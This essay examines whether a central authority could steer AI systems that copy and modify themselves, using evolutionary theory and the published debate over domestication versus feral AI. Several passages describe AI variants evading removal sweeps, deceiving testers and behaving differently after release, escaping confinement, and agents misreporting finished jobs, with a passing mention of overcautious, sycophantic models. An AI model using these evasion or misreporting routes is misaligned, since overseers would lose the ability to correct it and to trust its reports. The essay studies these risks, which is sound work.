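# Can a central authority steer AI systems that copy and modify themselves, and should they be studied or banned?

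## What it means to steer AI systems that copy and change themselves

Some AI systems can rewrite their own code, prompts or training, and some can copy themselves to other machines. A system that does both leaves descendants that differ from it. If those differences affect how many further copies each descendant leaves, the population can change over time without anyone planning it. Biologists call this evolution by natural selection. Since 2023, philosophers, biologists and AI researchers have argued about whether natural selection already acts on AI and how dangerous it would be. They also disagree about whether a central authority could direct it. A central authority here means one body, or several under common rules, with the power to permit or stop copying and modification by every developer and user.

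### Changing and copying

Most of the systems in dispute are agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them act, for instance by running commands on a computer. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a pair, a = (m, h). Here m is the model, whose abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers set by training, and h is the harness, which consists of the memory, tools, skills, prompts and workflows around the model. Under this definition, an agent changes when either m or h changes. This matters to anyone hoping to police such systems, because a change to the harness leaves the model file unchanged.

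Self-modification means that the system makes a lasting change of this kind to itself. Replication means making another working copy of the system, whether the system or a person does the copying.

Live-SWE-Agent, a bug-fixing agent covered in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), rewrites its own tools while it works. It can finish a job with different tools from those it started with, but it is still a single agent. A similar agent that can read the disk where its weights are stored could copy the file to another machine and start it there. Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that this is replication and that the copy is perfect, so the result is a second, identical agent, with the first unchanged.

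The term "recursive self-improvement" can easily blur the difference between a system copying itself and changing itself. In recursive self-improvement, a system improves itself or its successor, and the improved version makes the next improvement. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book* states that this could cause problems but is not replication. One system could repeat this process a thousand times in one data centre without ever leaving a second copy behind.

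### When a population of AI systems evolves

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: individuals differ (variation), offspring tend to resemble their parents in the traits that differ (heredity), and some variants leave more copies than others because of those differences (differential reproduction). None of these requires DNA, so Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety could apply them to software in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He calls heredity "retention" and defines it loosely enough to include developers building a new system by customising an old one or reusing its training data and architecture.

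Hendrycks also appeals to the Price equation, a piece of bookkeeping for how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. In its usual form it reads:

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{E(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}$$

Here z is the trait, w is the number of copies an individual leaves, a bar marks a population average, and Δz is the difference between a parent and its copies. The covariance term measures selection and is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The E term measures how the trait changes during copying.

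If a single weight file is copied a million times, every copy has the same z, so the covariance between w and z is zero. Each copy matches its parent, so Δz is zero too. The population has grown a millionfold but has not evolved. Hintze also concludes that a language model that replicates by copying its own file does not evolve.

Suppose ten agents run on that same file, and users have altered some of their prompts. Five have an instruction to keep working notes in a memory file and five do not. Copying an agent also copies its prompt. If the note-keepers work better, people might copy each of them three times and each of the others once. The next generation would then have fifteen note-keepers out of twenty, raising their share from 50% to 75%. All three conditions hold even though all twenty agents have identical weights, so an inspector who compared only the weight files would miss this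 evolution.

The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks argues in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) that modern AI systems already meet these conditions, since people copy models, models vary, and developers reuse and refine the better ones. This is hard to dispute under the minimal definition, but that definition also covers many other systems. For example, engineers often improve bus schedules with genetic algorithms, which vary candidate solutions, score them and build the next round from the best. Hintze uses this example to separate selection from self-replication, since selection improves the schedule even though the schedule cannot copy itself.

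The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich make a related complaint in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024). They argue that an evolutionary process can be more or less Darwinian, and that the more that intelligent agents direct it, the less it resembles evolution in the wild. Lewontin's conditions don't specify where variation comes from or who does the selecting. The complaint seems right. The conditions can establish that a population of agents will change, but predicting what it will change into requires knowing who or what controls the copying.

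### Breeders and ecosystems

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels define "evolvable AI" as AI whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. Their abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, describes two scenarios. In the "breeder" scenario, humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction. In the "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from an open environment, and control erodes. Boudry and Friederich make nearly the same distinction. They call an AI system domesticated as long as people control its reproduction, and feral if it starts copying itself without supervision.

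*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a breeder setting. The experiment began with one coding agent, built on a frozen model and given two tools, a command line and a file editor. In each round, a program picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those that score well and have few offspring. The parent analyses logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code, which yields a new agent. The program tests the new agent on a benchmark, a standard set of programming tasks, and adds it to the archive if it works and can still edit code. Otherwise, the program discards it. After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software bugs, had risen from 20% to 50%.

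The agents wrote all of those changes, but the researchers chose the benchmark and wrote the rule for picking parents. The benchmark acts as the evaluator (the test or judge that decides which variants stay). No agent could alter the rule for picking parents.

Tierra, a program from the early 1990s, is the standard example of an ecosystem setting. In it, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Nobody scores them, so a program succeeds by leaving copies. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* lists what such systems have produced: parasites, parasites of parasites, deception and arms races. All of this happened inside a sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer.

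Real cases lie between these two, as they do with animals. House cats live with people, but most choose their own mates, so biologists often regard their domestication as incomplete. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry count the Darwin Gödel Machine among the techniques "edging closer" to an ecosystem, while Boudry replies that humans still set the benchmarks. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, copy and alter, are harder to classify. Thousands of users pick the variants that suit them and nobody oversees the whole process, which could be described either as an ecology or as selection by many breeders.

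A system can also leave the breeder setting without escaping. Zong and colleagues use the term meta co-evolution for systems that revise their own evolution mechanism, including what may change, when, and how the results are judged. If the Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite its rule for picking parents, its agents would stay on the researchers' computers, but the researchers would have given up part of the breeder's job.

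### What an authority might be trying to do

People use "steering" to mean at least three things. An authority might try to prevent copying, allow copying but choose which variants survive, or direct change so that over many generations the population becomes, say, more honest or easier to shut down. Proposals in the literature mix these aims. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want to gate replication, treat model variants as genetic material and reshape selection pressures. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, likewise separate controlling replication, controlling heredity and reshaping selection.

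Preventing an AI system from copying itself does not stop it from changing. Even under the strictest ban on copying, Live-SWE-Agent would continue to rewrite its tools. There would be no population and so no natural selection, but within days the agent might still differ from the version the authority approved.

Choosing which AI systems survive also does not prevent copying. A company can decide which of its own agents to keep while strangers run altered copies of a model it released a year ago. Its choices affect only the systems whose copying it controls. Partial control may even backfire, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, because it favours the variants best at evading it.

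Choosing which agents survive is different from choosing how the population changes, and the Price equation helps show why. Imagine ten agents, five of which hide their mistakes from users. An authority identifies and deletes all five, then permits two copies of each honest agent. The covariance term, which measures the effect of selection, is −0.5, enough by itself to bring the share of concealers from one half to zero. But suppose that each new copy revises its own prompt to raise its score on some task, and that in six cases out of ten the revision brings concealment back because concealment helps the score. The E term, which measures how copies differ from their parents, is then +0.6. The share of concealers rises from 50% to 60%, even though the authority picked every parent correctly.

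The numbers are invented, but the mechanism does distinguish agents from livestock. An agent can pass on a prompt it rewrote an hour ago, whereas a calf does not inherit what its mother learned. A breeder of agents therefore has to consider how they change themselves between rounds of selection, as well as which ones to keep.

Even a breeder who controls both may select for harmful traits. Boudry and Friederich give the example of a military that selects AI systems for lethality. Those systems would be fully domesticated in the technical sense, but they would not be safe.

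Conversely, a central authority that cannot stop copying might still shift the population of AI systems by changing what users, companies and markets reward. Boudry thinks something like this is already happening, with firms, regulators and consumers all pushing AI towards obedience though none of them controls every copy. If that is correct, an authority's inability to stop all copying would not prove that AI cannot be steered.

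### How the debate arose

In 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would come to rule the world. The modern argument starts with a March 2023 paper in which Hendrycks claimed that competition between companies and between militaries would select for AI systems that deceive people and gain power. Boudry and Friederich posted the first version of their reply that November and published it in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025.

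Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) on 20 April 2026. They agreed with Hendrycks about the danger and disagreed with Boudry and Friederich by name. Boudry responded within a month in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), published in Quillette, then sent PNAS a shorter version as a letter. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered in *Reply to Boudry* (2026), which PNAS published on 2 July, arguing that the stakes were too high to wait for certainty. In a letter published on 10 July, Rana and Singh asked how a regulator would know that a system had become evolvable.

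This debate and the wider argument about AI risk have produced four positions. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want humans to keep "absolute and complete" central control over the reproduction of AI systems. Boudry and Friederich hold that people already steer AI through their ordinary choices about which systems to build, release and discard, and can continue to do so as long as they control reproduction. Supporters of a ban would forbid people to build or release systems that copy or improve themselves. Others want to study and measure how such systems adapt before anyone tries to steer them.

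The camps overlap. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry rejects most of the PNAS paper's reasons for alarm but endorses its proposal to ban releasing self-replicating agents into the wild.

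## The case for complete central control of AI replication

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want far more than the ban that Boudry accepts. They ask for central control that never fails, a standard that few safety regimes set. Their reason comes from evolutionary biology. When a measure kills most of a population, the next generation descends from the organisms it could not kill.

### Why they expect evolving AI to harm people

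Müller, Steels and Szathmáry begin by arguing that danger doesn't depend on intelligence. They worry about the point when AI systems become complex enough to evolve towards further complexity. Boudry quotes them as saying that this may be "a more critical milestone" than artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across all cognitive tasks. The rabies virus has no brain, yet it changes how mammals behave in ways that help it spread. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, a summary of the PNAS paper in The Brighter Side of News, gives the larger example of cyanobacteria, which without aiming at anything transformed the atmosphere through photosynthesis and made much of the planet hostile to earlier organisms.

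They then argue that evolution produces selfish behaviour when nobody chooses which programs reproduce. The parasites in Tierra skipped the resource-intensive steps of copying themselves and took what they needed from neighbouring programs. Their hosts evolved resistance. Cooperative programs appeared later, and cheats invaded them. Avida, another platform for digital evolution, kept each program in its own protected memory and rewarded it for logic tasks, but conflict between hosts and parasites still drove the evolution of more complex functions.

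These experiments are good evidence that replicators will cheat each other, but weaker evidence about how they will treat people, who were not part of the ecosystem. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry extend the argument to people by claiming that AI systems and humans share some resources, so an efficient replicator will sooner or later divert what people need to survive. In his later essay, Boudry answers that parasites almost never kill off their host populations and that viruses often become less lethal over time.

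The right precedent depends on whether the AI systems need people. A parasite dies out if it kills all its hosts, but cyanobacteria did not depend on the organisms they poisoned. Humans currently build, power and repair the computers, so the parasite is the closer comparison. This is only mildly reassuring, because rabies persists even though it kills almost every animal that falls ill with it.

The PNAS paper treats this dependence as one of two thresholds that AI has yet to cross. Szathmáry and the late John Maynard Smith popularized the idea of "major transitions" in evolution, rare episodes in which life acquires new forms of heredity and new kinds of individual. The paper suggests that AI might bring another, but AI cannot yet maintain itself, and deployment policy still limits its open-ended evolution. Companies could lift that limit by changing their policies, which helps explain why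 the three scientists put so much weight on control.

They also expect little time to react, because they think AI systems could evolve faster than living things, which depend mostly on random mutations for new traits. An AI system could pass on what it has learned and search public code for a function that helps it spread. It could also take a module from another system, much as bacteria pick up resistance genes from one another. "The potential speed of AI evolution is deeply alarming," Steels said in the announcement by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

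### How a leaky control selects for evasion

The arguments so far don't require control to be complete. That requirement comes from a claim by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry about containing things that evolve. In a passage quoted by Boudry, they write that an imperfect containment measure is "bound to undermine its own efficiency", because it creates the strongest selection pressure for getting round it. The only exception they allow is control that is "100% efficient". They base this on antibiotics, which the National Academies say have driven infectious bacteria to evolve defences against all but the newest drugs.

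Some invented numbers illustrate how quickly this could work. Suppose 1,000,000 copies of an agent are running around the world, and 10 of them have a trait that helps them evade removal. An authority runs a sweep that removes 99.9% of the ordinary copies but only 10% of the evaders. The survivors then copy themselves until there are 1,000,000 again, and the authority repeats the sweep.

| Sweep | Ordinary copies left | Evaders left | Evaders among survivors | Population removed |
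|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 991 | 8,028 | 89% | 99.1% |
| 3 | 110 | 801,098 | 99.99% | 19.9% |

An official who tracked only the share of copies removed would think the second sweep had gone almost as well as the first, and would have no warning that the third would fail.

The ratio of evaders to ordinary copies explains the speed. If $R_0$ is the starting ratio, and $s_e$ and $s_o$ are the fractions of evaders and ordinary copies that survive a sweep, the ratio after n sweeps is

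$$R_n = R_0\left(\frac{s_e}{s_o}\right)^n$$

Here the ratio of evaders to ordinary copies starts at about 1 in 100,000 and grows by a factor of 0.9/0.001, or 900, with every sweep. A sweep that removed only half of the ordinary copies would multiply the ratio by 1.8, and the evaders would need 20 sweeps to become the majority. So the more effective a sweep is against ordinary copies, the sooner the evaders become the majority.

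The result requires heritable variants. If all million copies are exact duplicates of one agent without the trait, about 1,000 survive each sweep by luck, perhaps because their machines were switched off that day. Their descendants don't inherit that luck, so the next sweep works just as well. But once a few evaders are present, exact copying no longer helps the authority, because it passes their trait on intact. An agent that can modify itself might also add the trait during a sweep. The NESS's *Evolving AI* (2026), a commentary on the PNAS paper, makes the more general point that AI systems could create the mutation they need to escape a control, while bacteria have to wait for it.

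The illustration also assumes that both kinds of copy grow equally fast. Evasion might slow growth, for instance if evaders have to stay idle for long periods to avoid notice, but it would have to slow growth enormously to offset a 900-fold advantage. Ordinary copies grow about a thousandfold after the first sweep, so the evaders' share of the population would fall only if they grew by less than about 11% over the same period. Under the gentler sweep, their share would fall if ordinary copies grew just twice as much as they did.

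Finally, the population has to survive. If the authority acts when there are only 100 copies, the chance that at least one evader is present is about 0.1%, at the same rate of one per 100,000. Even an imperfect sweep, which removes each ordinary copy with 99.9% probability, has about a 90% chance of removing all of them.

The condition "unless 100% efficient" is therefore too strong as a general rule. Imperfect control selects for evasion when some variants can evade it, pass that ability on, and have time to multiply again. Those conditions would be easy to meet in a large population of self-modifying agents and much harder in a small one caught early.

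### Why breeding AI differs from breeding animals

A government might avoid sweeps altogether by making sure that AI systems never reproduce without a human breeder. Boudry and Friederich take reassurance from the history of animal domestication. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the comparison is misleading, because farmers mostly select for traits, such as milk yield, that don't affect who controls reproduction.

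Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which risks "closing the very gap that enables human control", according to a line Boudry quotes from the paper. An agent that becomes good at finding and fixing software bugs may also become good at finding bugs in the software that confines it, even if nobody rewards it for escaping.

Boudry offers chess programs as a counterexample. Developers have selected them for playing strength for decades, and those that easily beat grandmasters are no harder to switch off than earlier ones. He is right that ability does not bring a wish to escape. But chess skill is useful only for chess, so the example is weak evidence about agents trained to find security flaws, persuade people and run servers. The risk from those agents depends on how much the abilities developers reward overlap with the abilities that would help an agent evade its developers.

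A breeder could reward controllability as well as usefulness. In their published reply, Müller and colleagues object that the two trade off against each other. For example, an agent that asks permission before each risky step will finish fewer jobs in a day than one that goes ahead without asking, so a company that ranks agents by jobs finished will tend to discard the one that asks. The size of this trade-off in practice has to be measured, and their reply gives no figures.

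They also doubt that breeders can tell what they have bred, because tests of complex systems will be "phenotypic", showing what a system does but not why. Such tests can easily miss rare disasters. If an agent does something catastrophic once in a million tasks, a tester who runs 10,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of seeing it, but 100,000 copies that each perform ten tasks a day would do it about once a day.

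Boudry accepts that developers will probably stop understanding how their systems work internally, and that this carries some risk. He points out that dog breeders managed for millennia without knowing any genetics. But an undetected flaw in one dog affects one household or litter, while an undetected flaw in an AI system is present in all its exact copies at once. More testing does not help if a system behaves well only while being tested. The NESS suggests that a deceptive system in a sandbox might convince its users that it is safe and then behave differently after release.

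These problems limit what control over copying can achieve, because an authority that approves every copy could still approve a faulty system. Complete control would at least let it withdraw that system once the fault was found, which is the best reason for wanting control when tests are unreliable.

A separate argument for making control central is that selection continues after a company releases a model. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry point out that platforms may prefer versions that hold users' attention or slip past filters, and that attackers will prefer versions that are good at attacking. Each later round of selection can restore traits that the company removed. Boudry replies that these are still human choices. A regulator responsible for the result has the same problem either way, because a rule that binds only the original developer does not cover the people who make the later choices.

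### Gates, pedigrees and penalties

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose interventions that each act on a different part of the Price equation. Gating replication limits w, the number of copies a system leaves. Treating model variants as genetic material limits Δz, the change between parent and copy. Reshaping selection pressures alters the covariance between traits and number of copies, so that systems with harmful traits no longer tend to leave more copies.

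Gating would require a person to approve each deployment and each attempt by a system to host itself. An agent could draft a plan to start ten copies of itself on rented servers, but it could not carry it out until someone approved. The gate works only if the agent has no other route to a server and the reviewer understands the request. A reviewer who faces thousands of requests a day will probably approve most of them by habit.

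Treating variants as genetic material means keeping pedigrees, or records of what each variant was derived from. Much of the variation among open-weight models comes from adapters, small sets of extra parameters that change a model's behaviour without retraining all of it, and from merges, which combine the parameters of two or more models. The Brighter Side of News describes a proposal to track the origins of adapters and merges and to review them. If an adapter was found to make models conceal their errors, good pedigrees would identify every model that had inherited it.

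A registry of adapters and merges would miss traits that agents pass on through prompts and memory files, but one that also covered every prompt would have to record ordinary office work. Rana and Singh suggest an assessment to help regulators decide which deployments need such controls. It would examine both the model and the agentic system around it.

To change selection pressures, the paper proposes routine tests that put deceptive systems at a disadvantage. This could work well in breeder settings, provided the tests also catch skilful deception. If they catch only clumsy deception, the sweep arithmetic applies to the tests too. The remaining measures are more familiar: licences, staged releases, audits, safeguards against abuse, ways for people to override a system, and more research into how models work inside.

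The package would still allow people to evolve AI deliberately. KVAB's *AI wetenschappers en evolutionaire biologen waarschuwen voor autonome evolutie van AI* (2026), a press release from the Flemish academy to which Steels belongs, calls evolution inside a well-defined sandbox an interesting way to find solutions that people would not easily find themselves. The three scientists object to AI evolving outside such a sandbox, and the press release also reports their call for fundamental AI research.

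### The dispute over precaution

These measures would be expensive, and nobody has yet observed an AI lineage evolve out of human control. Müller and colleagues respond with the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. They add that experts disagree about AI, but that the range of expert opinion includes the collapse of human society. They conclude that the only acceptable course is to act on the worst outcome in that range.

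Boudry objects that this counts the harms of a technology but not what people lose by going without it. He blames precaution about nuclear power for tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil-fuel pollution, and the ban on Golden Rice, a crop engineered to supply vitamin A, for tens of thousands of cases of blindness and stunted growth. He also writes that Denmark, Britain and other countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine during the COVID-19 pandemic for fear of blood clots, although COVID caused far more clots than the vaccine did.

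His examples are a stronger objection to the principle as Müller and colleagues apply it than to the Rio text. The term "cost-effective" in that text already requires governments to consider a measure's drawbacks, including forgone benefits. Müller and colleagues quote that wording but then replace it with a stricter rule based only on the worst case.

Another problem with the stricter rule is that control can have its own worst case. Boudry mentions that the forecasting scenario *AI 2027* ended in "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power". A body with absolute control over who may copy AI would hold a great deal of power. Anyone who reasons only from worst outcomes has to consider irreversible concentration of power as well as the collapse of society, and the rule gives no way to choose between them.

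Boudry also addresses the risk of catastrophe, rather than resting his case on forgone benefits. He notes that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a persistent critic of the precautionary principle, allows an "anti-catastrophe principle" for truly terrible and irreversible risks. Boudry concedes that if the experts who predict catastrophe are right, not even permanent bliss would be worth the gamble. But he doubts they are right, because he thinks many AI experts project the drives of evolved animals onto software and need more help from psychology and biology. This argument is weaker against Müller and Szathmáry, who are evolutionary biologists, than against some of the computer scientists they agree with.

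The disagreement about precaution becomes smaller when each measure's benefits have to justify its burdens. A ban on releasing agents that copy themselves without permission would burden few people, because few legitimate users need such an agent, and Boudry endorses it. Compulsory review of every adapter and merge would slow down thousands of researchers and hobbyists whose work is harmless, so justifying it requires better evidence of danger than an appeal to the worst case.

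### If complete control is out of reach

Complete control may be impossible. People already hold copies of open-weight models on private computers, and a rule does not delete them. If every available control is incomplete, and every incomplete control selects for evasion, the argument for complete control seems to favor leaving AI replication alone.

A control can select for evasion and still be worth having. When penicillin arrived in the mid-1940s, it easily cured most infections with *Staphylococcus aureus*, according to the National Academies. The bacteria evolved resistance, but the patients already cured stayed cured. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who asked in their paper whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment", similarly allow in their reply that stricter regulation could have constrained the known routes by which animal diseases reach people. Boudry answers that closing wet markets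 would have lowered the risk without eliminating it, but neither side treats the remaining risk as a reason to keep the markets open.

Even so, some partial controls could do more harm than good. In the illustration, the authority would have had ten evaders if it had done nothing, but it has about 890,000 after two sweeps and a period of regrowth. If evaders behave like other copies, the authority has only wasted effort. But if they evade removal because they are good at deceiving people, it has replaced a mostly honest population with a mostly deceptive one. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry have most reason to fear a policy of repeated, incomplete removal of a population that can grow back.

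Boudry agrees, for the same reason, that feral AI would be very hard to stamp out once it was spreading. But he expects an arms race like the one with computer viruses, not a catastrophe. Some viruses already mutate their own code to evade antivirus software, and defenders have kept up for decades. Whether they could keep up with AI depends on how fast it adapts, and the record with viruses is a poor guide to that because human programmers wrote most of them.

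An authority can combine several controls before an AI system is released. Biologists face much the same problem with engineered organisms, and they do not require any single barrier to be perfect. *Next generation biocontainment systems for engineered organisms* reports that guidance from the US National Institutes of Health treats an escape rate below one cell in 100 million as acceptably safe, but warns that this may not be enough as use grows. A litre of dense bacterial culture can contain about a trillion cells, so 10,000 would escape at that limit. An AI control with the same failure rate would fail about once a day if a million agents each tested it a hundred times daily.

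The National Academies recommend using two or more barriers with fundamentally different strengths and weaknesses to confine genetically engineered organisms. In the illustration, suppose that copies that survive a sweep meet another barrier before they can multiply, and that it stops 99.9% of them. About one of the original million copies would get through. With a further barrier of the same strength, the chance that any copy got through would be about one in a thousand.

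Combining barriers works only if the trait that defeats one does not help against the others. Human approval and deception tests do not meet this condition, since an agent skilled at misleading people might pass both. A limit on which machines can run the agent would fail for different reasons, so it would add more protection than another interview or questionnaire.

A central authority can set common rules that close the gaps between countries and companies where an unapproved lineage could grow undisturbed. But making everyone use the same approval check reduces redundancy, because a variant that learns to pass it in one place can pass it everywhere.

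## The case that ordinary human selection already steers AI

Boudry and Friederich think the people who build, buy and regulate AI already decide which systems are copied, in which case complete control over copying would matter less. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, but disagree with Hendrycks that AI will therefore become selfish, because his evidence comes from wild animals, which nobody bred selectively.

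### How Darwinian is AI development?

The argument uses a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree. He imagines a "Darwinian space", a kind of graph whose axes include how faithfully offspring copy their parents, how far success depends on an individual's own traits rather than luck, and whether small changes in a trait make only small differences to success. Wild rabbits are in the corner of this space where natural selection works best. Most computer viruses are further from that corner. They copy themselves in huge numbers but have no source of mutation, so there is no variation for selection to act on. Empires grow or shrink according to their strengths, but it is hard to say when one has reproduced.

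Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development differs from rabbit evolution in several ways. Rabbits inherit only from their parents, whereas an AI company can take a technique from a rival's latest release, so lineages can mix. Engineers can also throw out a design and start again. Boudry and Friederich consider direction the most important difference. Engineers have some idea of what a change will do before they try it, and they choose which results to keep. Boudry and Friederich give more weight to this choice. Even if a program generated the changes at random, the people choosing among the results would determine what the population became.

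A population does not always become safer as its evolution becomes less typically Darwinian. Gene swapping makes bacterial evolution less typically Darwinian, but it also helps antibiotic resistance spread. Mixed lines of descent and large evolutionary changes are therefore not reassuring by themselves. Reassurance has to come from directed selection, in which someone can see a harmful trait and decline to copy it.

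### Breeding for obedience

People have bred many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience. Owners often put down a dog that attacks people, or at least don't breed from it, so aggressive dogs tend to leave fewer descendants. This process meets all of Lewontin's conditions, yet it produces the opposite of selfishness. People have also bred fighting dogs, which Boudry and Friederich take as further evidence that the result depends entirely on what the breeder wants.

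They think much the same is true of AI. Developers decide which models to build, approve and release, and they try to weed out those that seem deceitful or power-seeking. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and competing with other models in the wild. Boudry adds in his later essay that competition between companies can strengthen this selection. He cites the commentator Will Rinehart, who argues that newer models score better on alignment tests (tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and that the race to release models has rewarded better alignment tools.

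Boudry admits that the same pressure has made AI "annoyingly risk-averse and sycophantic". This is good evidence that people are shaping AI, but weaker evidence that they are getting what they want. Few developers set out to build a sycophantic model, but users tend to rate agreeable answers highly, and training on those ratings makes models more flattering as well as more helpful.

Hendrycks thinks competition will override people's better judgement, because a company that tightly controls its AI will lose to one that doesn't. Boudry and Friederich cite aviation as a counterexample. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers care about safety. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the costly legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades,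 although critics had predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode standards.

Boudry and Friederich concede that AI may be harder to make safe than nuclear power or crops. Nuclear regulators can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, while AI could do harm in ways nobody has listed. Engineers also understand reactors much better than they understand AI models. Crop breeders had a similarly poor understanding of what they were changing, and some potato varieties became poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene.

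There is a further difference that I think matters more than either of these.

Markets select against harm that buyers suffer and notice. Airline passengers have every reason to choose a safe airline because a crash could kill them. But someone who buys an AI agent to break into other people's computers has no such reason to avoid it, since the harm falls on others. Regulation and liability law have to deal with the harms that markets don't select against. Boudry and Friederich count both among the pressures they rely on, so their case doesn't support leaving AI unregulated.

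They also agree that an AI system would subvert its domestication if it understood how people were selecting it and behaved well until release. But they suspect this objection is circular, since a system hides selfish aims only if it already has them. For natural selection to be the cause, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that.

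This is a fair answer to Hendrycks, but it covers only one way an AI could become deceptive. If training gives a model a hidden aim, evolution doesn't have to create that aim, and copying the model is enough to spread it. Boudry and Friederich set such cases aside as not Darwinian. Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives a system leverage over people whether the deception evolved or emerged from training.

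Boudry doubts that today's language models deceive anyone in the biological sense. A moth's deceptive wing markings help its genes spread, even though the moth has no idea what it is doing. By contrast, he argues that a language model's spread does not depend on whether it deceives anyone. That is plausible for a chatbot in a single conversation, but less so for agents that users copy according to their results. Suppose users keep whichever agent reports finishing the most jobs, and some agents report jobs they haven't finished. If the users can't check, they will make more copies of the agents that misreport, whether or not those agents understand what they are doing.

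### Many breeders with different aims

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that the domestication argument assumes centralised control. Users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions of open-weight models spread. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they write that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology".

Boudry, who condensed his essay into the PNAS letter *Domesticated, not feral* (2026), replies that selection by many uncoordinated people still counts as breeding. Thousands of people produced medieval crop varieties and the older dog breeds through their own choices, without a central programme and often without meaning to change the breed. He also thinks it is a safeguard that people select for different things, because this makes any one type of AI, such as a selfish and domineering one, less likely to take over everywhere.

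Research on domestication supports his claim about the number of breeders. Spengler, Tang and Dal Corso (2025) describe a shift from models of rapid, deliberate domestication to models of slow, unconscious processes in many parallel lineages. But this research also weakens the claim that breeders had foresight. *A universally applicable definition for domestication* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2025) points out that a useful trait is not evidence that anyone selected for it. Large grains increase crop yields, but they seem to have evolved because seedlings competed in farmed ground. Dry rice farming attracted the red junglefowl that became chickens, and people took more than 500 years to start eating them.

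Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for cases where people favour certain animals without planning to alter the breed. Much selection among open-weight models probably works like this. A hobbyist who downloads the version that writes the liveliest dialogue isn't thinking about what its descendants will be like.

Variety among models helps limit the harm from a hidden flaw, which would be everywhere at once if everyone used the same model. But having more breeders also creates more chances for one of them to produce something dangerous. If 1,000 independent breeders each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

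Variety also doesn't prevent one type from dominating if it multiplies much faster than the others. Suppose 100 groups of users each run 1,000 copies of their own variant. Ninety-nine groups keep their numbers steady, while the last breeds agents for running scams and doubles its numbers every month. The scam agents would be in the majority after seven months and make up about 91% of the population after ten. Dogs can't multiply that fast. The main limit on the scammers is that somebody has to pay for the computer each copy needs. This leaves people with some control until agents can earn or steal the computing power themselves.

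Selection after release can more than cancel a developer's good choices. Suppose a company discards half of the variants that are good at evading content filters and none of the others, and platforms then make three times as many copies of each variant with this skill as of each one without it. The ratio of skilled to unskilled variants first halves and then triples, ending 50% higher than it started.

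Boudry regards these later rounds as human choices too, and compares them to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be addictive, where the harm is real but comes from people pursuing profit. The comparison explains well who is to blame, but it gives less reason to think that ordinary selection steers technology well, because cigarette makers had full control over their product and used it to make cigarettes more addictive.

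### Where breeding ends and blind selection begins

Rana and Singh object that no measurable threshold separates breeder settings from ecosystem settings. Boudry and Friederich's test for domestication is who controls reproduction, so an agent that criminals breed for hacking counts as domesticated, and so does a chatbot that a company breeds to keep lonely people talking.

But selection can remain largely blind even when people do all the copying, and Boudry and Friederich themselves give evidence of this when they discuss memes, the biologist Richard Dawkins's term for units of culture that spread by copying. They write that when people copy songs, rituals or beliefs without much reflection, the evolution is relatively blind and can favour addictions, superstitions and fads that work against the people who spread them. In *Darwin's LLMs*, bturtel applies similar reasoning to AI. On this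 view, a trait or a pattern of weights evolves by making people more likely to copy the model that has it, even though the model can't copy itself.

Boudry finds it unhelpful to describe domesticated things as manipulating the people who select them. Breeders' taste already explains a cocker spaniel's floppy ears, so there is no need to say that its genes manipulate breeders by producing them. This explanation works because breeders can see the ears and know that they like them. So it helps to ask whether the person choosing knows about the trait and could stop choosing it.

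A company might run 100 versions of a companion chatbot and automatically send new users to whichever version holds their attention longest. One version spreads because it makes users feel guilty about logging off. If a manager reads the conversations and keeps that version anyway, the harm comes from a human choice, and a fine or a lawsuit could change the manager's mind. If nobody has noticed the guilt-tripping, selection for it is blind, because people chose only the measure of success. The company could still end that selection by changing the measure.

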